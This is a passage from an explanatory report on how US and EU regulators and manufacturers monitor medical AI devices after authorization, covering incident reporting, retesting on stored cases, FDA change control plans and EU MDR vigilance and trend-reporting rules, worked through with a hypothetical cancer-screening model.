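ECRI has also collected reports of problems since 1972, and in 2026 it extended its reporting network to AI. Reporting is free and confidential. ECRI investigates each report, tells the sender what it found, and issues hazard reports to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators when it identifies a safety risk. The network accepts reports of errors that staff caught before they reached a patient, which hospitals do not have to report to the FDA. Like MAUDE, it still depends on someone noticing the error, so it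 too is likely to receive few reports of missed cancers.

An ECRI survey shows how hard it can be to notice an AI error. Although most of the 124 respondents were responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance, 35% were unsure whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Another 31% had encountered one, and 34% had not. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is small and doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes, since one respondent may work at a clinic with a single tool and another at a hospital with dozens.

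### Retesting the model on stored cases

Pooled outcomes always arrive late. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), from the Paragon Health Institute, a health-policy think tank, proposes a faster check for some devices. The manufacturer could periodically rerun the test cases with known answers from its FDA application and confirm that the device's results were still acceptable. The intervals between checks would start short and grow longer for devices that proved stable.

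Suppose the screening fleet's stored set has 500 cancers and the model originally flagged 450 of them. If an update cut that to 400, the test would show the drop the same day, before any hospital installed the update. The comparison is also more precise than one between two groups of patients, because it uses the same cases for both versions of the model.

| Fault | Retesting on stored cases | Pooled outcomes from hospitals |
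|---|---|---|
| An update lowers sensitivity | Catches it the same day | Catch it after the wait for diagnoses |
| A supplier changes a foundation model inside the product | Catches it if the test runs on the live version | Catch it after the wait |
| New scanner software alters the images | Misses it, because the stored images are old | Catch it if enough hospitals are affected |
| The model has always missed a rare tumor | Misses it if the stored set has few such tumors | Catch it if the registry records tumor type |
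| Results don't reach the doctor | Misses it unless the test covers the whole route | Catch it only if the registry records delivery |

A retest that fed correct values directly into the QRISK2 formula would have missed the errors, but a test that started with complete patient records might have revealed them. Finding the Philips fault would have required sending a test recording through the live system.

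A fixed schedule with growing intervals also works poorly for faults introduced by updates. If the manufacturer tests a stable product once a year, a bad update will remain in use for six months on average before the next test, long enough for the fleet to miss 250 extra cancers. The manufacturer should retest after every change, whatever the schedule. It also has to keep the stored cases out of the model's training data, or the model could do well on them while getting worse on new patients.

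Coleman and Pencina recognize that stored cases are not enough for devices with built-in randomness, such as those based on generative AI, so they propose also monitoring these devices in use. The electronic health record system would collect wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining performance. Hospitals with the same device would share summaries of their results from stored cases and from monitoring in a registry, which would send alerts to the FDA, the manufacturer and the other hospitals. The FDA would set general goals, and hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies would run the registry.

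The proposal limits the extra surveillance to devices that could seriously harm patients and whose answers to identical inputs may vary. An ordinary screening model gives the same answer to the same image every time, so it would apparently be left to the existing safety processes, even though it can still lose accuracy when scanners or patients change. The limit is meant to avoid spending money on low-risk products, which is reasonable, but the risk of a shared fault depends more on how many hospitals use a product and how hard its errors are to notice than on whether its answers vary.

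### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Hospitals are reluctant to send patients' scans to a central database, but calculating sensitivity doesn't require the scans. For each software version, a hospital could send just the number of patients with a confirmed cancer and the number of those the model flagged. Coleman and Pencina propose something similar, with software at each hospital turning patient records into anonymous summaries. Even counts can occasionally identify someone, for example if a small hospital reports one cancer in a particular age group, so a registry might have to combine small groups.

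Investigating the cause of a fault takes more than counts, because engineers may need to see the images the model got wrong. One possibility is to run the analysis at the hospitals that hold the images. Bruce (2026), in *Boston Children’s, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI*, reports that ARPA-H, a federal research agency, is funding HARBOR, a platform for AI research on images that never leave the hospitals. The same approach could also let an analyst test a suspect model at many hospitals without collecting their scans.

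Matching each AI result with a later diagnosis is probably the largest cost. A woman may have gone to a different hospital, and someone has to decide whether her tumor was already visible on the earlier exam. Coleman and Pencina warn that expensive surveillance would favor wealthy health systems, and that few hospitals will do it if it is too burdensome. Retesting avoids most of this cost because the correct answers for the manufacturer's cases are already known. Pooling outcomes could cost less if a few dozen hospitals followed up their patients thoroughly, instead of all 100 doing it poorly.

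Commercial secrecy is harder to address. Under the Paragon proposal, the manufacturer would keep the device's code, test data and pass marks confidential. That makes companies more willing to take part, but a hospital that learns only that a product passed can't tell whether the test included patients like its own. An independent organization could review the test cases and pass marks in confidence and publish the sensitivity.

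The proposal is voluntary, and Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join because finding faults early protects them from lawsuits and damage to their reputation. But the fear of lawsuits could keep them away. A company that learns from a registry that its product has fallen below its labeled sensitivity may have to report a malfunction, and patients' lawyers could later ask when it found out. The companies with the most doubtful products have the least reason to volunteer. The FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on some devices already on sale, but it considers this authority limited and lacks the staff to use it much more widely. Hospitals could make participation a condition of purchase, though a small hospital would have little leverage unless larger ones demanded the same terms.

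## How does US regulation follow software that changes after authorization?

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. This approach suits a hip implant better than AI software, which may get several updates a year. Software is adaptive if its model changes after authorization, either because the manufacturer releases updates or because the model keeps learning from new data. Models that keep learning are still rare. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI, notes that manufacturers generally lock their models after authorization and then change them only in controlled steps.

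### When does a change need a new submission?

The manufacturer of a 510(k) device needs a new 510(k) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. For a smaller change, it only has to keep a record in its own files, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The threshold is lower for the few AI devices that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the approval.

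The manufacturer decides which kind of change it is making. The maker of the hypothetical screening model might replace the code that resizes images, consider the change minor, and send the update to all 100 hospitals. If the new code blurred the images slightly and sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the change would have needed a submission, but the maker wouldn't have known that when it decided. The FDA would have no record of the update. Rules about planned changes also can't prevent accidental ones, such as the misconfiguration at Philips.

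A new submission can also delay a correction. If new scanner software had lowered the model's sensitivity to 80% and retraining would restore it, a six-month wait for authorization (an invented figure) would result in another 250 missed cancers.

### What is a predetermined change control plan?

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes changes a manufacturer intends to make to a device after authorization. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA authorized the first plans as early as 2020, according to Covington. Congress gave them a basis in law only in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

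Section 515C, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, requires a device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company can't use a plan to sell a weak model now and improve it later. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device its maker compared it with. If another company wants to show that its own product is equivalent to a device with a plan, it must compare its product with the version from before the planned changes.

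The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. In one of its hypothetical examples, software monitors the heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms.

| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often updates will come, and whether all sites get the same one | Retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms |
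| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and install the update, with pass marks set in advance | False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | One risk to assess is that a quieter model could miss real emergencies |

Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points (the FDA leaves both figures blank). The company retrains the model and tests it on patients whose data were not used in training. If false alarms have fallen significantly and the results statistically rule out a sensitivity below 88%, the company can update the labeling, tell users and install the new version. If the model fails because of the planned change itself, the company has to record the failure and leave the old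 version in place.

In a second version of the FDA's example, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The company wants to advertise this, but it must file a new submission because the plan did not cover prediction or how to test it.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. The new version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears). The manufacturer kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not appreciably worse than the previous one in any subgroup tested.

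### Do these plans make fleet-wide faults likelier?

A predetermined change control plan makes updates easier to release, so a manufacturer will probably release more of them, and each one can introduce a fault at every hospital that uses the software. If a company goes from one update a year to four, its new tests have to catch three-quarters of the faults that used to get through, or the number of faulty updates will rise. The FDA also reviews the test method instead of each result, so it may not notice if an update barely passes.

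If the pass mark allows a margin of 5 points, the screening model could lose almost 5 points of sensitivity and still pass, given a large enough test set. The fleet would then miss nearly 250 more cancers a year. A 2-point margin would limit the additional misses to 100 a year but require a larger test set. If the test allows a 2.5% chance of passing a model right at the limit, an update that leaves sensitivity at 90% would need a test set with about 470 cancers to have a 90% chance of passing with the 5-point margin, and about 2,600 with the 2-point margin.

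Small losses can also add up. If the company compared each version only with the one before it, five updates that each lost 2 points could all pass while the model fell from 90% to 80%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the latest one.

An average can also hide a loss in a subgroup. If an update raised sensitivity from 90% to 94% for most cancers but cut it to 60% for a type that makes up a tenth of them, overall sensitivity would rise slightly, to 90.6%. Only a separate test on that type would reveal the loss, and a test set of 470 cancers would include about 47 of that type. The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk subgroups they need to evaluate, but a manufacturer can't separately test a subgroup it hasn't identified.

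Releasing an update in stages can limit the harm from faults that the tests miss. In the screening fleet, the company could install a new version at 10 hospitals first, or run it silently there while radiologists keep using the old one. The table uses the earlier assumptions that radiologists find 80% of cancers without seeing the model's output and that biopsies confirm these within about six weeks. In the table, a bad update lowers sensitivity to 80%, and a good one raises it to 92%.

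| | All 100 hospitals at once | 10 hospitals first | Silently at 10 hospitals first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Time to detect a bad update | 2 months | 6 months | Up to 6 months |
| Extra cancers missed because of a bad update | 83 | 25 | 0 |
| Cancers missed by delaying a good update | 0 | 45 | 50 |

If the company is 95% sure that the update is good, a six-month trial at 10 hospitals leads to about 44 missed cancers on average, while releasing it everywhere leads to about four. So a long trial is a poor choice for an update that improves sensitivity, provided someone checks the results after the full release. If nobody does, a bad update could stay in use for years. For an update that only adds a feature, delay causes no missed cancers, so starting small is clearly better.

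A short first stage is nearly always worthwhile. Two weeks at 10 hospitals would be long enough to reveal crashes, disappearing exams, or a jump in the share of women flagged. If the update is good, the delay would mean missing three or four cancers.

The FDA asks whether a manufacturer has criteria or a plan for going back to an earlier version, which is quicker than writing a patch. It also asks how users will see which version produced a result, and how the company will track both adverse events for each update and wrong diagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. Good answers would fill several of the gaps in MAUDE reports. The FDA also asks whether the company will run data from exams done before the update through the new model, if the data are still available, and tell those patients about important differences. This step was the hardest part of a correction in the cases described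 earlier.

These are examples of topics to consider, though, and the FDA says not all of them apply to every device. None specifically covers a staged release.

A plan can also allow local adaptation, in which each hospital gets its own version of the model. One bad update is then less likely to harm patients everywhere, but faults are harder to find. If 100 hospitals have 100 versions, analysts can't simply pool the results, and a fault in the retraining method may look like 100 local problems.

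A plan with strict tests and real monitoring should make bad updates easier to catch than when a company judges a change to be minor and tells nobody outside. But a plan with wide margins and little monitoring mostly makes the model easier to change.

### How many devices have one?

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 28 (17%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Of those 28, 15 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. A JAMA Health Forum study by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, covering 2023 to 2025, also found that most makers of AI devices don't use these plans. The study described this as a "missed opportunity" to improve performance, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

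Many devices change without a plan. In the 2026 analysis mentioned earlier, 45% of authorized radiology AI devices had received version updates. The two figures cover different groups of devices, but together they suggest that many updates reach hospitals either through new submissions or because the manufacturer judged the change to be minor.

Uptake may be low partly because a plan covers only changes a company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that makers of innovative AI often can't predict future changes. A plan would help if a manufacturer expected to retrain its model for a new brand of scanner, but probably not if a pandemic changed who was in hospital.

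The number of plans also doesn't measure how much monitoring they include. The FDA asks whether there is a plan to monitor performance in real use "and, if not, why it is not necessary", so a company can propose no monitoring beyond what every manufacturer must do.

### What can the FDA require after authorization?

All manufacturers have to report certain harms and malfunctions and run a quality system. Since February 2026, the quality rules have incorporated an international standard, ISO 13485, which covers monitoring feedback, handling complaints and correcting products that don't meet their specifications. A maker of AI software has to investigate a complaint about a missed cancer, but that duty doesn't require it to measure the software's sensitivity in use.

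The FDA can ask for more in some cases. Manufacturers have to submit periodic reports on devices with premarket approval, but nearly all AI devices came to market through the 510(k) route. When the FDA creates a category for a new type of low- or moderate-risk device, it can set special requirements for that category. Under section 515C, it may also require a change control plan to include performance requirements for updates and notification if the device doesn't work as intended.

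That last power could be very useful against fleet-wide faults. If the screening model had a plan, the FDA could require its manufacturer to tell users when sensitivity fell below a set level. But submitting a plan is voluntary, and a company that submits one may take on duties that its competitors avoid, which gives manufacturers a reason not to do so.

Section 522 of the same act applies whether or not a device has a plan. It lets the FDA order a manufacturer to study a moderate- or high-risk device already on sale if its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It also covers some implants, some life-supporting devices that patients use outside hospitals, and devices with significant use in children. The manufacturer must propose a study within 30 days of the order and begin it within 15 months. The FDA can usually require up to three years of surveillance.

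A screening model that misses cancers would seem to qualify for a section 522 order, but confirming a fault this way could be slow. If the manufacturer took the full 15 months to start the study and the diagnoses took another year, the fleet would miss more than 1,100 extra cancers between the order and the result. A study of stored exams with known diagnoses could be much faster. Either way, the FDA first needs a reason to suspect the product, so section 522 is better for investigating a suspected fault than for finding an unknown one.

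Most of what the FDA has written specifically about monitoring AI is advice. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices over their whole life discusses monitoring plans to detect data drift and respond to safety problems, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed it among those to finalize in the fiscal year ending September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The FDA's current advice on change control plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final.

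| Document | Date | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 522 (ordered studies) | 1990, later amended | Law | Yes |
| Section 515C (change control plans) | December 2022 | Law | Yes |
| Quality system rules | February 2026 | In force | Yes |
| Guidance on change control plans | December 2024, reissued August 2025 | Final | No |
| Guidance on AI devices over their whole life | January 2025 | Draft, due for completion by September 2027 | No |
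| Request for comment on real-world performance | September 2025 | Consultation | No |
| Guidance on decision support | January 2026 | Final | No |
| Discussion paper on generative AI | August 2026 | Comments closed October 19; draft guidance planned | No |

Guidance doesn't bind companies, so finalizing the draft would not make monitoring compulsory. But a manufacturer that ignores it may face more questions when it applies for authorization. Once a plan is part of an authorization, the company has to follow it. The FDA warns that departing from an authorized plan would generally put the device in violation of the law and could lead to a seizure or an injunction.

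### Who should do the monitoring?

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked about performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It also sought ways to identify and deal with drift in inputs and outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. The request drew more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarized.

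Manufacturers mostly wanted no new rules. AdvaMed, their largest trade group, argued that quality systems already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that companies already collect device logs and complaints, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

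The duplication argument is reasonable for faults that people notice, because a company that gets 50 complaints about a frozen screen doesn't need a special AI rule to investigate. But logs contain no diagnoses, and doctors rarely report a missed cancer if they don't know the software missed it. Existing systems also work only if companies run them well. RAPS notes that complaint handling and feedback are among the most common problems FDA inspectors have found under the new quality rules, which apply to all devices.

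The Medical Device Manufacturers Association suggested that locked models may carry less risk and not need monitoring after launch, while models that update themselves might need it. Locked models can't learn something harmful from new data, but they can still drift. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had fixed coefficients, yet its alerts surged when COVID-19 arrived. A mammography upgrade can likewise disrupt a model that hasn't changed. Monitoring only models that update themselves would therefore leave out most AI on the market, including many products vulnerable to drift.

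The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and health care providers, took a middle position, favoring required studies for high-risk devices and lighter oversight for administrative software.

The American Hospital Association asked the FDA to require manufacturers to monitor their AI, with anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance depending on the risk. It argued that hospitals can't easily find flaws in "black box" models, and that small rural hospitals may lack the staff to try. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

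Manufacturers and hospitals would each benefit from leaving the cost to someone else, but hospitals have the better case that manufacturers should be responsible for the analysis, because one company can do it far more cheaply than 100 hospitals can. Since manufacturers lack the diagnoses, a workable rule would probably require them to measure accuracy and hospitals to send them counts of confirmed cases, perhaps with payment for smaller hospitals.

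Patients asked for things that neither group emphasized. Andrea Downing, of the patient-rights group the Light Collective, wanted evaluations to count extra appointments, delays and distress. Dan Noyes, an AI strategist with a chronic illness, wanted patients to know when AI contributes to decisions about their care and when a model changes. Telling patients could also help find faults. If a woman knows that software read her mammogram, she can tell the doctor who later finds her cancer, and the doctor is then more likely to consider whether the software missed it.

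### Generative AI and the offer of later proof

Generative AI makes the problem harder because it accepts open-ended questions and can give different answers to the same one. In its discussion paper of August 18, 2026, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorization in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. It describes three possible kinds of monitoring, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026):

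- retesting the device periodically against thresholds set in advance
- having clinicians review samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for declines in performance caused by changes in patients, data or the underlying model.

Retesting has the same limits as any other test on stored cases. Clinicians' reviews can find strange or dangerous answers, but reviewing random samples is an inefficient way to find rare errors. In the screening fleet, the fault causes one extra miss per 2,000 exams. Reviewers would need to sample about 6,000 exams to have a 95% chance of including at least one of these extra misses, and it would look like any other miss. They would learn much more from a sample of women with confirmed cancer.

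The FDA is also considering how to control changes, with options ranging from a note in the manufacturer's files to authorization before each change, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A change control plan could work for updates that the manufacturer makes itself, but it is harder to write one for a foundation model that another company may change without warning. For such a model, the plan could require the same tests after every change by the supplier, and a contract could keep the old version running until the new one passed.

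Accepting less evidence before launch, as conditional clearance does, would work better for tools whose errors show up quickly than for cancer screening. The FDA would also have to be willing to withdraw products that failed, and the conditional drug approvals described earlier are not an encouraging precedent.

In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) writes that FDA guidance already allows later data to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, also thinks the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Under the quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative model can drift without a design change. In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA leaves the legal question open and says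 the paper proposes no policy.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, but it wants objective criteria and gradual steps. The Chamber fears that a rigid grid of risk categories would lead companies to design products around the category boundaries instead of the actual risks, and that badly calibrated rules would discourage investment and delay useful products.

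Companies may wait a long time for FDA guidance. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. A draft on generative AI is among the FDA's priorities for fiscal 2027.

### Does the FDA have the staff?

Relying more on monitoring would add work at an agency that, as described earlier, lost AI scientists and could not fill new recall positions in early 2025. The published figures don't show how many people now review change control plans or would read monitoring results.

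Reading routine results need not take many people. If manufacturers sent a standard quarterly report on each of the 1,614 listed devices, and each report took two hours to check (a guess), the work would take about seven full-time employees. Investigating the bad results would take far more time and skill, especially if companies used different measures. Change control plans could free some reviewers by replacing several submissions with one, though it would take longer to review.

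### Which clinical software is outside the system?

None of these rules apply to software that is not legally a medical device. *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use* (section 520(o) of the act) excludes software for administration, general wellness, and storing or displaying records. It also excludes some decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. Decision support is excluded only if it does not analyze medical images or signals such as an ECG, and if the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. The screening model analyzes images, so it is a device.

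Under guidance from 2022, the FDA generally treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. Under the January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency still considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can check its reasoning. An urgent warning such as a sepsis alert is a difficult case because a nurse may have no time to check the reasoning behind it.

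The exclusion assumes that a professional who can check a recommendation will notice if it is wrong. The QRISK2 errors give reason to doubt this, because they lasted about seven years even though the formula was public and doctors could replace the values that the software had filled in. A similar American calculator might well fall outside device regulation, in which case nobody would have to report such a fault to the FDA, and a correction would not appear in the recall database, however many patients the fault affected.

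Generative AI is now the largest regulatory gap. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way, but hospitals use it for other tasks, such as drafting notes. Consider a hypothetical update that makes a note-writing tool leave out one drug allergy in every 10,000 notes. If 100 hospitals each produced 500,000 notes a year, the tool would omit 5,000 allergies a year across the fleet, or about one a week at each hospital. Staff at each hospital might well blame whoever signed the note.

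Groups that want more monitoring of devices don't necessarily want it for decision support or administrative software. The AHA advised the FDA to concentrate on tools for diagnosis and treatment instead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the agency to decide whether a product is a device before assessing its risk, and argues that using generative AI shouldn't by itself make a product a device. That approach makes sense for a tool that schedules appointments. It is harder to justify for software whose legal purpose is administrative but whose errors enter the patient's record, where other doctors and other software will rely on them. ECRI's voluntary network accepts reports about AI problems, but it can't order a company to investigate or notify its other customers.

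## How does the European Union's system differ?

American reporting rules mostly apply after someone notices a death, an injury or a malfunction. In the European Union, a manufacturer also has to look for problems even when nobody has complained. The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, which took effect in May 2021. A parallel regulation covers laboratory tests and would apply to a product like the microbe-identification system with gaps in its library.

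### What does the manufacturer have to watch?

Article 83 requires a manufacturer to collect data on each device's quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically" throughout its lifetime. Article 84 requires a written plan for doing so, which must cover complaints, scientific literature, registries and public information about similar devices. The plan must also set indicators and threshold values for deciding whether the device's benefits still outweigh its risks. It must include further clinical follow-up unless the manufacturer can justify leaving it out.

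For the hypothetical screening model, the obvious indicator is sensitivity, with a threshold of perhaps 88%. A manufacturer that measured sensitivity would see it fall from 90% to 80%. But the law lets the manufacturer choose its indicators, so it could instead track complaints per 10,000 exams. That rate would hardly change, because doctors rarely attribute a missed cancer to the software. The quality of the plan therefore depends a good deal on whether the notified body objects to weak indicators.

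The company must also summarize its findings at intervals that depend on the device's risk class, which runs from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III. Software that informs a diagnosis is at least class IIa, and it is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health. The screening model would probably be class IIb. Under Article 85, makers of class I devices write a short report and update it when necessary. Under Article 86, makers of devices in the other classes write a periodic safety update report, every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa.

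In these reports, unlike in American adverse-event reports, the manufacturer must give its sales of the device, estimate the number and characteristics of the people using it, and, if practicable, say how often they use it. With such figures for the TruDi navigation system, an investigator could have checked whether adverse-event reports had risen faster than the number of operations. However, the public does not see the manufacturers' reports, and notified bodies must evaluate them only for class III devices and implants. For other devices, the manufacturer makes the report available to its notified body, and to national authorities if they ask.

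An annual report is also slow. Suppose the diagnoses needed to detect the screening fault take a year to accumulate, and the manufacturer analyzes them only when it writes its report. The next report is due six months later on average, by which time the fleet has missed 750 extra cancers. Under the law, surveillance should continue between reports, so a careful manufacturer would find the fault sooner.

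### When does a wrong diagnosis count as an incident?

European law defines an incident as "any malfunction or deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device", and includes some use errors, inadequate instructions and side effects. This definition suits drift better than the American definition of a malfunction, because a fall in the screening model's sensitivity to 80% is a deterioration in performance, and nobody has to decide which of the year's 1,000 misses the fault caused.

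An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. Diagnostic software does harm indirectly, through what a doctor decides or fails to do because of its output. Guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, gives misdiagnosis, delayed diagnosis and absence of treatment as examples of indirect harm. "Might have led" covers near misses, so a malfunction that makes the software miss a tumor can be a serious incident even if a radiologist catches the tumor.

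Article 87 sets three deadlines, which run from the day the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious public health threat
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in health
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

A missed cancer would often fall under the 15-day deadline. The harm can be serious, but a company that sells screening software will have listed missed cancers in its risk analysis, so it could argue that it anticipated the harm. A fault confirmed at all 100 hospitals might qualify as a public health threat, which has a 2-day deadline.

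Manufacturers who are unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway, which is stricter than the American rule. This should produce more reports about doubtful cases, but only if someone tells the manufacturer about them. The MDR requires member states to encourage doctors and patients to report incidents, but does not itself require hospitals to do so. Some countries, including Germany and France, have made reporting compulsory for health professionals.

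### Could trend reporting reveal a shared fault?

Article 88 comes closer than any other rule in either system to legally requiring a statistical test for fleet-wide faults. Manufacturers must tell the authorities about a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks and has led, or may lead, to risks that are unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

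The rule applies to the rate of incidents, where a fault like the one in the screening fleet is visible. A hospital that sees five unusual cases a year has no trend to report, but the manufacturer can add up the cases from 100 hospitals. The manufacturer must also specify its statistical method and observation period in the surveillance plan in advance, so it can't easily switch to a test that gives a more favorable result after seeing the data.

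The EU's system compares how often problems occur with the frequency the company predicted in its technical documentation and product information. This could reveal a weakness the model has had from the start, which a comparison with the device's own past would not detect. If the company predicted that the model would miss 10% of cancers and it has missed 20% since its first day, its miss rate is double the prediction even though it has never risen.

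The rule has a gap for diagnostic software. It covers incidents that are not serious, while a missed cancer that could seriously harm a woman belongs under Article 87. The rule suits false alarms better. If an update doubled the number of healthy women the model flagged, most of them would suffer only worry and a second exam, and the manufacturer would have a trend to report. The regulation for laboratory tests avoids the problem by covering a rise in "expected erroneous results" compared with the test's stated performance, as the European Commission's *Manufacturer Trend Report Document* explains. The same wording in the MDR would fit imaging software well.

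The method also matters more than the legal wording. On the earlier assumptions, a manufacturer that counted complaints about missed cancers would take about nine years to detect the doubling, while one that compared the model's results with confirmed diagnoses would take about a year. Both could claim to be testing for trends. The law doesn't set a significance level either. A company that tested every month at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, which is a good reason to choose a stricter test, but a company could also choose one to avoid having to report real trends.

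Evidence that a trend report has ever exposed a fault in clinical AI is hard to find. *Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), a draft dated more than four years after the MDR took effect, still opens with the question of when a manufacturer has to submit a trend report. This suggests that many companies were unsure what the trend-reporting rule required, though it doesn't show that they ignored it.

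### Who puts the reports together?

A manufacturer sends a serious-incident report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred, so evidence of a shared fault can be split among several authorities. Suppose the screening fleet is spread evenly over ten countries, and a bad update raises the number of reported crashes from 20 a year to 40. Each authority sees its reports rise from two to four, but chance alone would produce four or more in one normal year out of seven. Across the whole fleet, the chance of 40 or more reports in a normal year is less than one in 10,000.

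The MDR brings the evidence back together in several ways. The manufacturer sees all the reports it has filed and must investigate each serious incident. Under Article 89, authorities coordinate their assessments when similar incidents occur in more than one country, with the authority where the manufacturer is based usually taking the lead. Article 90 also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to work with member states on systems that actively search the combined data for trends and signals.

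That search depends on EUDAMED, the European database on medical devices, which the EU is introducing in parts. Registration of companies and devices became compulsory on May 28, 2026, according to Trevino in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The parts for certificates and for authorities' market surveillance started on the same date. The part for incident reports, trend reports and safety notices, which matters most for finding a fleet-wide fault, was not in that first group. Until its use is compulsory, reports go separately to national authorities, which have to alert one another.

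Notified bodies want to see the data as well. Team-NB (2026), their European association, describes access to EUDAMED as an "enabler of patient safety". No single manufacturer could detect a shared fault from its own complaints, but a notified body that certifies several chest X-ray tools might notice that all of them had begun to fail in the same way, perhaps because they use the same foundation model.

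If a device needs correcting to reduce the risk of a serious incident, the manufacturer takes a field safety corrective action. It normally reports the action to the authorities before starting, but can act first in an emergency. It then sends users a field safety notice, which must explain the malfunction and the risk without understating it and tell users what to do. Unless the case is urgent, an authority can comment on the draft. Its content must be the same in every country unless there is a good reason for it to differ.

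The Commission's template for these notices includes a section on whether users should follow up patients or review their previous results, and calls for a justification if not. For the screening fleet, this section would cover whether to reread the year's exams. The hospitals would still have to do the rereading, and the notice is addressed to them, not to the women.

Outsiders can see much less than in the United States. Field safety notices are public, and people can look up registered devices, but Europe has no equivalent of MAUDE, where anyone can read individual reports. For now, the notices are on national authorities' websites, so Ren and colleagues had to collect theirs from 18 countries. A European hospital with five puzzling misses can ask the manufacturer or its national authority whether other hospitals have had the same problem, but it can't easily check for itself.

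### What happens when the software changes?

A European certificate covers the device as the notified body assessed it. If a planned change could affect the device's safety or performance, the manufacturer generally needs the notified body's approval first. The details depend on the risk class, because for class IIa and most class IIb devices the notified body examines the technical documentation of only a sample. As in the United States, the manufacturer first judges how much a change matters, and may judge wrongly.

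European rules on device identifiers do address one weakness of MAUDE reports. A software change needs a new device identifier if it alters the original performance, the safety, the intended use or the interpretation of data, and the rules give new or modified algorithms as an example. A minor revision, such as a bug fix, changes only the production part of the identifier. If reporters copied the whole identifier, an investigator could tell which version was running when each error occurred. The change that unintentionally blurred images in the earlier example might still be released as a minor revision, but the production part of the identifier would change.

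BSI (2026), a notified body, presented draft time limits for such approval reviews, including 30 days to assess a change request, with pauses while the manufacturer answers questions. If a retrained model would restore the screening fleet's sensitivity, a 30-day wait would mean about 41 more missed cancers. The EU has since adopted uniform requirements for notified bodies in Implementing Regulation 2026/977. Predictable time limits should help patients as well as companies, because a manufacturer that can't predict how long approval will take may delay a useful correction.

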